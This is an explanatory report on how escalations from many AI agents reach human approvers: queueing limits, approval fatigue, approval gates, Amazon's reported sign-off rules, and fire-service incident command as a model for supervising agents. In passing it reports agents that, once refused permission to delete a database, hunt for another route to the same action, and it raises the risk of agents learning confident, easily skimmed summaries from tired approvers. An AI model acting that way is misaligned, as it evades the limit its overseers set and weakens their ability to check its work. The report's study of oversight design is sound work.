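# Routing escalations from many AI agents without overloading the people who decide

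## What an escalation is, and why the person at the top runs out of time

AI agents are programs, built on large language models, that do multi-step work by running code, calling other software and sending messages. They work mostly on their own, but occasionally an agent reaches a decision it should not make alone and passes it to a person. For example, a company might run 100 coding agents and have one engineer who is responsible for what they do. One agent is about to delete an old database table, another has instructions that leave out which time zone a sales report should use, and a third has found a password in a public file. All three message the same engineer, who has perhaps three minutes for each while the other agents keep working.

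Something close to this already happens at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read what their agents write. In Claude sessions, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), whose title comes from an employee's description of the job. A waiting agent costs little, though, and *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) pointed out that the first study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The effect of waiting on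 the quality of the answers may matter more.

### Three kinds of escalation

An *escalation* is a decision, question or warning that an agent, or a program that monitors agents, passes to someone with more authority. Some technical designs use the word more narrowly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), for example, defines escalating as routing a decision to a higher authority and suspending the agent until that authority responds. That definition fits the database table, but it fits the sales report less well because the agent can write most of the report before anyone settles the time zone.

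An agent sends a *request for approval* when it has a specific action ready but needs a person, the *approver*, to allow it. Most of these actions are harmless, so the approver spends nearly all their reading time confirming actions that were fine anyway, and the reading helps only in the rare case when they stop one. The approver can also approve a request in a second without reading it.

A *question about intent* comes from an agent whose instructions leave something open. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of two agents running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that stop at the same moment. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, the other whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. A person can't resolve either question by approving it automatically, because they have to remember what the business wants or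 decide it on the spot. Wang and colleagues count the interruption separately from the time spent answering. If the agent finds the answer in old records and withdraws its question, the person has already been interrupted but doesn't have to spend time answering. They therefore recommend that agents keep working and searching after they have asked.

A *warning* reports that something is wrong, often without proposing an action. The reader must find out whether it is true, then what it means, then what to do, and dismissing a false warning can take as long as confirming a true one. Suppose the 100 agents each take 60 actions an hour and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. The monitor then produces 60 false warnings an hour, three times as many as one engineer can handle at three minutes each. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even a low rate of false positives can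 overload a review queue when nearly everything the agents do is benign.

Agents often escalate for reasons other than getting approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on half a million completed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and used Claude to classify why it stopped. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for missing credentials or access (12%) and getting approval before an action (11%). About half the stops were therefore questions about intent, and warnings were not among the common reasons. The approval figure is probably low for the product as a whole, because Claude Code's default settings also make the user approve each action, and the count seems to exclude those prompts. Still,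 a system that lets the engineer answer only yes or no would be unsuitable for many escalations.

### Who does the task and who answers for it

*Responsibility* here means doing the task, and *accountability* means answering for it. When the engineer gives an agent the job of tidying a database, the agent takes on the responsibility, but the accountability must stay where it was because nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, makes this point and recommends linking each agent's identity to a named owner who is accountable for its configuration and behaviour.

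The *accountable decision-maker* is the one named person who must answer for a decision, whether they made it or delegated it. This person is often also the approver, but the two roles can easily fall to different people. For example, a colleague on night duty may approve a deletion that the engineer still has to answer for in the morning.

The *escalation path* between the agent and that person sets who sees an escalation first, who sees it next and by when, and what the agent does if nobody answers. That last setting, the *default on silence*, can be to wait, stop safely or proceed. An engineer with a long queue may leave more cases to this default than they decide themselves.

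### The simplest queue

Suppose requests reach the engineer at random, at an average rate of λ an hour, and the engineer can clear μ an hour. A new request finds on average L others ahead of it, counting the one the engineer is reading. Each takes 1/μ hours, and so does the new one when its turn comes, so the mean time from request to answer is W = (L + 1)/μ. The average number of open requests also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each stays open, L = λW, a relation known as Little's law. Putting the second equation into the first gives

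W = 1/(μ − λ).

An engineer who needs three minutes for a decision clears 20 an hour.

| Requests an hour | Engineer busy | Mean time to an answer | Open requests, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour | 19 |
| 20 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

At 10 requests an hour, each of 100 agents can escalate only once every ten hours, and at 20 an hour, once every five. For comparison, Anthropic's own staff intervened 3.3 times per Claude Code session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August. At 3.3 per session, 100 sessions a day would mean 330 interventions, or about 41 an hour over an eight-hour day, twice what the engineer can handle. Some interventions are users stepping in without being asked, and agents have improved since December, but modest improvement would not close a gap this wide.

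The table also shows that when arrivals rise from 18 to 19 requests an hour, the number of open requests rises from nine to 19, so one extra request an hour keeps ten more agents waiting. An agent working on its own task can't see how much it delays the others. Wang and colleagues studied a richer model, in which agents can search for an answer before or after asking. They proved that no ranking worked out separately for each agent is optimal, because the question the person should take first depends on all the others in the queue. In their synthetic tests, a policy that accounted for these mutual delays had an average cost 18–31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask. In a case study with real agents, the policy made little difference when the person could answer at once.

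Hiring a second engineer raises the limit but doesn't remove it. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, models escalations as random arrivals to any number of operators, and the expected wait still grows without bound once arrivals reach the operators' combined capacity. Under *SARC*, even a stable queue is useless if the expected wait is longer than the period in which someone could still reverse the action. If no operator can answer within that period, unanswered requests must be denied by default. *SARC* also treats the arrival rate as a design choice, because the designers write the rule for what agents must escalate. A company that writes this rule without counting its reviewers is setting a waiting time without knowing how long it will be.

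The formula assumes that escalations arrive at random around a steady average rate and that the person's attention is steady. Both assumptions fail in practice. Agents that share a codebase also share its faults, so one broken service can set off dozens of questions at once. A period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them is called an *alarm flood*. The average rate can also drift. In the simulated software team of *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), escalations become more frequent as technical debt (the accumulated problems caused by shortcuts in the code) builds up, and unanswered ones carry over into the next work cycle. An agent that stops to wait can't ask anything else, which limits the queue. With one open request each, 100 agents can't build a backlog of more than 100, but at that point all of them have stopped working.

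The engineer also can't spend all day reviewing requests. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. If meetings and other work take half of each hour, the engineer clears 10 requests an hour instead of 20, and the workload goes from comfortable, as in the first row of the table, to hopeless, as in the last. The three-minute reviews also get worse through an afternoon because of *approval fatigue*, the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests accumulate. The formula doesn't account for this decline.

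### Delay and careless approval

An overloaded approver can fail by answering too late or by answering without reading. Working faster shortens the delay but makes careless answers more likely. Near the limit of the approver's capacity, the temptation to hurry is strong because a few seconds per decision have an immediate and disproportionate effect on the wait. If each decision takes three minutes and 19 requests arrive an hour, the mean wait is an hour. Spending nine seconds less on each decision cuts the wait to half an hour. If the approver spends ten seconds more, to check one more line of the request, requests arrive faster than they can be answered and the queue never clears.

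Delay is also easy to see, because blocked agents and late projects show up on a dashboard, whereas a careless approval looks the same as a careful one until something breaks. Reid and colleagues warn that this saturation of oversight can be under way long before any failure gets through. They advise organisations to set a maximum review load per person and to track how long reviewers look at each request and how often they catch errors planted on purpose. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. That means choosing delay, which is better wherever waiting is safe but a poor choice for a warning about an attack in progress.

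Escalating more cases out of caution does not solve the problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that reviewing every case appears to give them equal scrutiny but reduces the scrutiny each one gets. In a model from *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), the guard program that escalated more actions had the worse outcome, because its routine requests drew on the same attention that the dangerous one needed. The study involved no human reviewers, so it shows that plausible assumptions about fatigue can produce this effect, but not how large the effect is in practice.

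### Four views and five questions

If the engineer can't safely work faster, the system needs fewer escalations, more people to handle them, or software between the agents and the people. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the task as weighing the burden of interrupting a person against the risk of letting an agent act alone. People who accept that description still disagree about the remedy.

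One approach is to have a single approver, a named person who must say yes to every consequential action, and to accept that the agents will go only as fast as that person does. Another is to build a chain of command with several *tiers*, each of which settles some cases and passes the rest up. It has a small *span of control* (the number of people, agents or units that one supervisor directs) and *unity of command* (each reports to exactly one supervisor). In a third approach, which several AI developers have put into practice, an *automated reviewer*, usually another AI model, allows, blocks or escalates each action, and people decide only the escalated cases. The last approach is to grant authority in advance. The accountable decision-maker sets limits, agents act freely inside them, and people step in by veto.

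These views differ on five questions. The first is how many agents one person can supervise, which determines how many tiers a chain needs and whether a single approver is possible at all. The second is whether asking a person more often prevents more harm, which the case for universal approval depends on. The third is whether escalations get stuck at the top or lost on the way there, since each tier relieves the person above it but adds a place where a warning can be lost. The fourth is what happens when many agents ask for help at once and the escalation path was sized for the average hour. The fifth is who answers for decisions that the person at the top never saw, which will be most decisions under every arrangement except universal approval.

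## First view: one named person approves every consequential action

Under this view, the engineer with 100 agents keeps the final say over anything that matters. Agents may read files, run tests and draft changes on their own, but they stop and wait for the engineer's approval before deleting a table, sending money or publishing something.

Business leaders have defended human checks of this kind, though usually not for every action. In Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), Allan Thygesen, Docusign's chief executive, called for "checkpoints for human experience and judgment". George Lee of Goldman Sachs said the bank uses human checkers, especially for sensitive work, because the technology is probabilistic.

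### The case for asking first

A veto is most valuable when an action can't be undone. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents can make costly or irreversible mistakes, that reviewing finished output doesn't reliably reveal them, and that tests before release can't cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. Someone therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it is working.

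A rough calculation shows when to require approval before an action. If an action is harmful with probability p, the harm costs H, and the approver catches a share d of the harmful requests, asking first saves an average of p × d × H per request. Suppose one table deletion in 1,000 is a mistake, each mistake costs $100,000, and the engineer catches 80% of them. Asking first saves $80 per request, against perhaps $5 for three minutes of the engineer's time. Even an engineer who caught only one mistake in ten would save $10. But if the engineer could check afterwards and recover 90% of the loss from a backup, that would save $72. Asking first would then be worth only $8 more, and the cost of keeping the agent waiting could easily exceed that. If each mistake costs only $1,000, asking first saves 80 cents per request, which is less than the engineer's time costs.

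One approver can also notice conflicts between agents. The agent asking to delete the old table may have no information about another agent's sales report that reads from it, and each request looks fine by itself. Mitchell and colleagues describe failures in which one agent doesn't pass on information that another needs, or the agent that needs it doesn't request it. An engineer who has seen both requests can connect them if they still remember the report when the deletion request arrives an hour later.

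The arrangement also makes clear who decided. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing a company's agents, uses approval to separate an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to allow it. If one named person holds that authority, they can't claim after a bad deletion that a colleague or the agent made the decision.

### The two-person rule

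Some organisations apply a *two-person rule* to their most dangerous acts. Two authorised people must take part, and each must know enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step. In the launch centres for the US Air Force's Minuteman nuclear missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Hawaii's emergency agency adopted a two-person rule after one employee sent a false missile alert to the whole state in 2018.

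The rule works best if the two people check independently. If each misses one harmful request in ten and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if both rely on the same misleading summary from the agent, they will tend to miss the same requests, and the second approval adds little. Having a second engineer countersign every request also takes up that person's time without shortening the queue.

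An agent and its approver don't count as a pair under the rule. The agent isn't an authorised person, and an engineer who gave the agent its task is partly checking their own idea. A company with two human approvers can still have one accountable decision-maker, but it has to name that person in advance. Otherwise each approver can assume that the other read carefully.

### How an approval gate works

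An *approval gate* is the point in the software where an agent stops and waits for a person's decision. In OpenAI's software kit for building agents, a developer can mark a tool, such as one that cancels a customer's order, as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the call, according to OpenAI's documentation. The program saves the paused run, shows the approver the proposed action, records the answer and resumes. Because the run is saved, the answer can come much later and from a different process. If the agent has called another agent to do part of the job, that agent's request still reaches the person in charge of the original run, according to *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the same kit.

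OpenAI's example code shows the approver only the tool's name and the inputs the agent has chosen. For a deletion, those inputs might be little more than the table's name, so the approver can't tell from the request whether anything still uses the table. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing the action, the agent's reason for it, what will change and how to undo it. It also recommends grouping related requests, so that an agent with five files to write asks once.

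The developer also has to decide what happens if the approver doesn't respond. In an example from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, an expense claim waits up to seven days for approval, and the system then returns the approver's name with the answer. Under *UPA*, an unanswered request either ends the operation or leaves it on hold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* also allows the agent to continue with a safe alternative, which is more suitable for drafting a report than for making a payment.

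Someone must also decide which actions are consequential. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lets agents take harmless, reversible actions, has them notify the user of recoverable ones, and makes them wait before deleting data, sending money or publishing. It counts sending an email as recoverable, which is odd because nobody can reliably take back an email once someone has read it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, and warns that coarse categories block safe actions while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

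A refusal works better when it includes a reason, which a gate that records only yes or no leaves out. In an article by The Next Web, a technology news site, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, described agents that fixate on deleting and recreating a database when asked to upgrade it. If the agent learns only that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to do the same thing. Brandwine reported much better results from explaining that the deletion would disrupt live systems.

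### Sign-off at Amazon

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website and app went down for nearly six hours after a faulty software deployment. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that a briefing note from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on any AI-assisted change.

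Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers both the reported rule and the denial. Fortune (2026) also relayed a Financial Times finding that an earlier version of a document for the meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents and a later version didn't. These conflicting accounts don't establish that the sign-off rule ever took effect.

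There is better evidence that Amazon temporarily tightened controls on changes to critical systems. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, described a 90-day programme to add "controlled friction" to changes in roughly 335 systems. These systems include ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The programme could be consistent with Amazon's denial, since restricting changes to important systems need not single out engineers who use AI.

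Amazon did confirm one new requirement at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. After a December 2025 disruption to a cost-tracking service, which it blamed on a misconfigured role rather than AI, it began requiring peer review for production access, meaning access to the systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents' access. Peer review of access also demands much less than approving each action, because one review may cover everything the engineer or agent does afterwards.

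Senior sign-off probably would not have prevented the one retail incident that Amazon linked to an AI tool. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The AI's advice had already gone through a person before it affected the website, and a more senior person would have helped only if they knew the wiki was outdated or checked whether it was.

By June, Brandwine was arguing openly against frequent approvals. He told Lyons (2026), in *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, that people asked to approve agents' actions repeatedly do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". This is a security executive's judgement, not a measurement, but it is a reason to doubt that a company can keep adding sign-offs and get the same care each time.

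### Designing the work around the approver

Mitchell and colleagues think oversight fails largely because companies design agent systems around the agent and leave the person overseeing it to adapt. The approver has to follow a plan, a stream of tool calls and the agent's explanations, usually while doing their own work. Routine requests encourage quick, habitual judgements, and people don't easily switch to careful reasoning when an unusual one arrives. They also get less practice as the agent does more of the work, so they are less prepared to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

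Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that careless approvals could make future agents harder to oversee. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The paper's evidence that AI use weakens thinking is indirect in places, since one of the studies it cites measured brain activity while people wrote essays, rather than while they approved an agent's actions.

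They want developers to slow the approver down for important decisions. The engineer could write down their own view of a deletion before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a short question about the assumptions behind the approval. The system could offer several options instead of one proposal to accept or reject. For other decisions, they want developers to save the approver's attention by setting limits within which the agent needn't ask, grouping related changes into one review, and using software to check whatever doesn't need human judgement.

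Like Reid and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues would track review times and plant errors to test the approver. They would also watch for approvers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise, and a missed error would trigger a break or retraining. Measuring precisely how often an approver misses errors takes many planted errors, though, because someone who misses a quarter of all errors still has about a 6% chance of catching all ten in a test of ten. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without overseeing any better.

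Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that organisations using agents enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, use shifts for long-running jobs and have people practise regularly without AI. The approver should have the expertise to judge the work and shouldn't benefit from its approval. The company should also drop output targets that discourage careful reading, because an approver whose manager counts completed reviews has a good reason to rush them. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) admitted that parts of Amazon had measured AI use by counting things like code changes and reviews, and called these metrics deeply flawed, though still correlated with useful results.

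Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as a plan unfolds. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because tired people don't read them closely and the explanations can be wrong. Both arguments are reasonable, but many of the proposed remedies add time to each request. An engineer who already receives 19 requests an hour can't spare even ten more seconds on each, so most of this advice can be used only after the number of requests falls.

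### Can people do the checking at all?

A more basic objection is that people may be poor at this kind of checking even when they have time for it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that the great majority of the evidence showed people couldn't reliably do what any of these policies expected.

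People reviewing an algorithm's output sometimes accept wrong answers and sometimes reject right ones. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode algorithms that recommended release, and so detained more defendants. The savings calculation above leaves out errors like the judges', in which the approver blocks a good action. But Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

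The objection applies only partly to coding agents. An engineer can often find out whether any program still reads from a table, whereas a judge can't look up whether a defendant will be arrested again. The engineer can therefore check the action properly, although this takes longer than approving it unchecked and the approval gate has to supply the right information. Green's evidence applies more directly when the approver has to predict something, such as how customers will react to a price change.

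Green's other criticism is that oversight policies create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies push the blame onto low-level operators. This is a problem for anyone who values a named approver mainly for accountability. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists accountability and error correction as separate roles a human can fill, so a company might keep an approver who catches few mistakes because someone has to answer for them. But if the engineer had only three minutes and a table name to go on, the company mostly gets someone to blame. Green would require government agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A company could similarly test its approvers on planted errors before counting their approval as a safeguard.

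### Asking rarely

Defenders of the single approver can accept much of this criticism and ask for fewer approvals. Brandwine, despite his criticism, would use human approval "judiciously, where you absolutely need it". A company could require approval only for irreversible actions, have the engineer approve plans instead of individual steps, and run no more agents than the engineer can follow.

Suppose each agent needs approval for two actions an hour, and each approval takes the engineer three minutes. Five agents then take up half of the engineer's time. If the engineer instead spends ten minutes reviewing a plan for each agent's next four hours of work, half of their time is enough for 12 agents, and they can see more clearly how the plans conflict.

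But an agent may not follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and they count this among the risky shortcuts. The agents Brandwine described tried to delete a database, and an engineer who had approved a plan to upgrade it would have had no warning. So the agent still has to stop before an irreversible step, even if the engineer has approved the plan. If each plan has one such stop, and each stop takes the engineer three minutes, the engineer can handle nine agents instead of 12.

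Having one named person approve every consequential action may be acceptable for a small team, or for work where a single mistake would be very expensive. A company that wants to keep all 100 agents running would need 12 approvers, and an approver might not notice that one of their agents is about to delete a table that another approver's agent still needs.

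## Second view: a chain of command in which nobody supervises more than a few

If a company needs 12 approvers for its 100 agents, it also needs someone to notice when two approvers have allowed conflicting actions. In a chain of command, the approvers' supervisor does this, and the person at the top decides only what nobody below had the authority or knowledge to settle.

Fire services in California built such a chain in the 1970s, called the *Incident Command System* (ICS), and emergency services across the United States now use it. It is a closer comparison for agents than an ordinary company hierarchy because it must take in crews that may never have worked together and grow as fast as the emergency does.

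### The fires of 1970

Between 22 September and 4 October 1970, 17 major wildfires burned half a million acres of southern California, destroyed nearly 700 structures and killed 16 people. The fire services were willing to help each other, but according to the US Forest Service report *FIRESCOPE* (Chase, 1980), they lacked a central source of current information. They therefore found it difficult and sometimes impossible to decide which fire should get scarce crews. Radio traffic was heavy and spread over many frequencies, and the agencies used different terms, procedures and command structures.

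A congressional subcommittee recommended $900,000 for research, mainly expecting better ways to map fires from the air. The researchers and fire agencies soon concluded that better maps wouldn't be enough, and they designed a coordination system called FIRESCOPE. ICS was the part for managing a single incident. A second part, the Multiagency Coordination System, helped agencies decide which incident should get scarce crews and equipment, so that no commander had to weigh their own fire against everyone else's.

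The agencies agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976 and used parts of ICS on several wildfires in 1978, according to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*. By 1981 fire agencies throughout southern California were using it, increasingly for emergencies other than fires. In *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System*, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) traces that system, first published in 2004, to this programme.

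### How ICS divides the work

Each incident has only one ICS organisation, however many agencies take part. The *incident commander* at its head is responsible for the whole operation. The planning section collects information, predicts what the fire will do and prepares alternative plans. The operations section, which Chase calls "Suppression and Rescue", directs the crews in the field. Logistics supplies food, fuel, radios and spare crews, and finance tracks costs.

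Within operations, the basic unit is the *strike team*, such as five fire engines under one leader. Strike teams make up divisions, each covering an area or a function, and on a large fire divisions make up branches. Under unity of command, an engine crew takes orders only from its own strike team leader. Crews from another agency generally stay under their own supervisors, who take direction from the agency in charge.

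The span rule appears in FEMA's training material *ICS Feature*, which says a supervisor should have three to seven subordinates, ideally no more than five. But FEMA's *NIMS Management* calls the one-to-five ratio a guideline and adds that effective management often needs significantly different ratios. A company that treats five as a fixed limit is therefore stricter than FEMA.

The structure grows and shrinks with the incident. On a small fire, the commander may both plan and direct the engines. As more crews arrive, the commander hands over functions one by one and adds a level of supervisors wherever someone has too many people to direct. When crews leave, those positions close.

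The commander sets objectives for a fixed *operational period*, usually 12 to 24 hours, and the planning section turns them into a written plan. This limits escalation considerably, because a division supervisor who knows that the fire must not cross a certain road by evening can decide alone where to send a bulldozer, without having to guess or ask. The commander can change the objectives for the next period, so supervisors don't have to reopen the plan every time something unexpected happens.

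*14 Management Characteristics of NIMS*, from the training firm EMSI, also lists formal transfer of command and unified command. In a transfer, the outgoing commander briefs the incoming one and everyone learns who is now in charge, so two people don't give conflicting orders during a shift change. Unified command applies when several agencies have legal authority, for example when a fire crosses a county line. In Chase's design, each agency keeps command within its own area, and the agencies coordinate their plans at a jointly staffed command post.

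Unified command is awkward for anyone who wants one accountable decision-maker. If an agent's database change affects both sales and payments, the two department heads can agree on one plan, as two fire chiefs would, but the company should also settle in advance which of them decides if they disagree.

### How far a request travels

Suppose an engine crew is protecting a house and needs a second engine. The captain asks the strike team leader, who has four other engines and can move one. If all four are busy, the strike team leader asks the division supervisor, who can take an engine from another team. If the division has none to spare, the request goes to the branch director (if there is one) and then to the head of operations.

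The incident commander hears about it if no engine is available anywhere on the fire, or if moving one would mean giving up an objective. The commander can then ask for engines from outside, and the regional coordination centre compares that request with those from other fires.

Normally the request stops with the strike team leader or the division supervisor, because they control the engines. A supervisor who controlled nothing could only forward the request, which would add a delay without sparing the commander any work. A team leader in a company who receives agents' questions but isn't allowed to answer them would have the same effect.

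In ICS, crews may share information directly with each other, but orders and formal requests for resources go through supervisors. Agents could work the same way. The agent that wants to delete an old table could ask all the others whether they still read from it, then take the answers to the one supervisor who can allow the deletion.

### Does ICS work?

Chase reported a preliminary estimate from a 1974 economic study that the full FIRESCOPE design could save more than 15% of the yearly cost of fire protection and wildfire losses. This was a forecast, made before the agencies had agreed to use ICS. Chase admitted that the partner agencies never reached full agreement on the design.

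Some of the best-known support for this view comes from *The Incident Command System* (Bigley and Roberts, 2001), a study of how one fire department used ICS. The study found that a very bureaucratic system could produce flexible and reliable organisations. Commanders added and removed parts of the structure as the fire changed, and people switched roles. Authority could temporarily move to whoever had the relevant expertise, whatever their rank. Firefighters could also improvise within limits their colleagues understood.

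Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, were more doubtful. They drew on the work of federal urban search and rescue teams and concluded that ICS works best when its users already form a community and face fairly routine demands. It works less well when many volunteers and unfamiliar organisations arrive and organise themselves. They therefore objected to treating ICS as a universal way to manage disasters. Jensen and Waugh (2014), in *The United States' Experience with the Incident Command System*, found that research on ICS was still thin for such a widely used system.

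The two earlier studies are largely compatible. A single fire department, whose members train together and fight fires regularly, meets nearly all of Buck and colleagues' conditions. So the evidence supports ICS for trained people doing familiar work, but it is weaker for anyone who adopts the organisation chart without the training.

Agents meet some of these conditions easily. A company can give 100 agents the same vocabulary and procedures in a second, and much of their work is routine. But the firefighters Bigley and Roberts studied could improvise safely because they knew from experience what their colleagues would do. Written instructions may not be a good substitute for that experience.

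### Incident command in software

Software companies have borrowed ICS to handle outages. O'Reilly's *Scaling the Incident Response*, a chapter from a handbook for operations teams, describes a critical application that slows down after a change. The incident commander begins with three specialists on a conference call. More people join until there are nine, five of them database administrators, and the call starts to get unmanageable.

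The commander then groups the database administrators, appoints one of them as leader and sends them to a separate call. Only the leader reports back. The leader doesn't have to be their usual manager or the most experienced person in the group, but the others have to support whoever it is. The commander now listens to one person instead of five, and the database administrators can argue about causes without interrupting everyone else.

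O'Reilly puts the usual span at five to seven people, not counting support roles such as the person who records events. The handbook also recommends transferring command when a commander is tired or struggling. This is a practical answer to approval fatigue, but it requires a second qualified person who is rested and available.

The handbook distinguishes several meanings of "escalate". In software, it can mean taking a decision to a more senior manager or calling the next person on the list when the first doesn't answer. In the fire service, it means requesting more or different resources, and O'Reilly recommends that software teams adopt this meaning. The advice also applies to agents, because when a supervisor's queue grows, calling in another supervisor at the same level adds capacity, while passing decisions to someone more senior only moves the queue.

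A client once asked the handbook's writers what a fire department does when an engine is sent to a fire and doesn't turn up. The question astonished them, because engines always turn up unless they break down. People in software companies do miss alerts, so every tier needs a named substitute and a time limit.

Google also bases its incident management on ICS, as its engineers explained in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016). The commander keeps every role they haven't delegated, and a handover takes effect only when the new commander explicitly accepts it. During an incident, only the operations team may change the affected system. Agents could easily follow this last rule, since 100 of them can investigate a fault at once while only one group has permission to change anything.

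But an outage ends after a few hours, and the people on the call go back to their normal jobs. Agents work every day, so a company that supervised them through ICS would have to pay for the whole structure all the time.

### How many supervisors 1,000 agents would need

This structure requires many supervisors. If each one directs at most five agents or five other supervisors, a company with 1,000 agents needs 200 supervisors for the agents, 40 for those 200, and so on up to one person.

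| Tier | Supervisors, span of five | Supervisors, span of seven |
|---|---|---|
| First, directly above the agents | 200 | 143 |
| Second | 40 | 21 |
| Third | 8 | 3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 1 |
| Fifth | 1 | none |
| Total | 251 | 168 |

The totals are so large because a supervisor with a span of s turns s reports into one, which reduces the number by only s − 1. Getting from N agents to one person at the top therefore takes about (N − 1)/(s − 1) supervisors. With a span of five, that is about one supervisor for every four agents, however many agents there are. The engineer's 100 agents would need 25 supervisors, about twice the 12 approvers they would need without a chain.

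Most companies would not run agents on those terms. They can count escalations instead of agents or let AI agents fill the lower tiers.

Counting escalations makes sense because an agent that asks for nothing takes up little of its supervisor's time. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents escalates once every ten hours, which makes 100 requests an hour. A supervisor who spends half their time on three-minute requests can take ten an hour, so the first tier needs ten people. If they settle four-fifths of the requests, 20 an hour go up to two people on the second tier. Those two pass on four an hour to one person at the top, which brings the whole chain to 13 people.

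The chain of command is also fairly quick, because each person answers ten requests an hour, spending six minutes on each on average. A request that goes all the way up takes at most about 18 minutes, and the average request takes a little over seven.

More generally, if r requests arrive per hour, each person handles c per hour and each tier passes on a share p, the chain needs about r/(c(1 − p)) people. If each tier settled only half of its requests, the same company would need 21 people in five tiers. If each agent escalated once an hour instead of once every ten hours, the company would need 125 people, even if each tier settled four-fifths of its requests.

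These figures are optimistic, because the cases passed up the chain are harder and probably take more than three minutes each. Each first-tier supervisor would also be responsible for 100 agents, 20 times FEMA's ideal span, and might know too little about any one of them to settle four-fifths of their requests. A supervisor who has to look up what the agent is doing before every answer will also need more than three minutes.

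If AI agents filled the two lowest supervisory tiers of the chain with a span of five, 240 of the 251 supervisors would be software and 11 would be people. This is cheap, but it works only if the AI supervisors can settle the escalations they receive and recognise which ones to pass on.

### One lead and 999 helpers

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with 1,000 agents, in which one lead had 999 helpers and there were no middle tiers. The agents had to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

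The experimenters told the lead to split the problem into parts and assign them. They told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask it about unclear tasks. The team finished in 28.7 hours without direction from a researcher, while an earlier proof by dozens of agents under one researcher had taken 11 days. The new proof was a seventh the length of the earlier one and used a third as many output tokens, the units of text a model writes.

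A lead with 999 subordinates has 200 times FEMA's ideal span, so the result shows that a very flat team of agents can finish a hard project. But several features of the experiment reduced the lead's work. The agents shared a database where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work, much as an ICS planning section tracks crews. In earlier attempts at the proof, agents had lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

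Lean also checked the helpers' proofs for correctness, so neither the lead nor a person had to. People had already supplied the outline: 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof.

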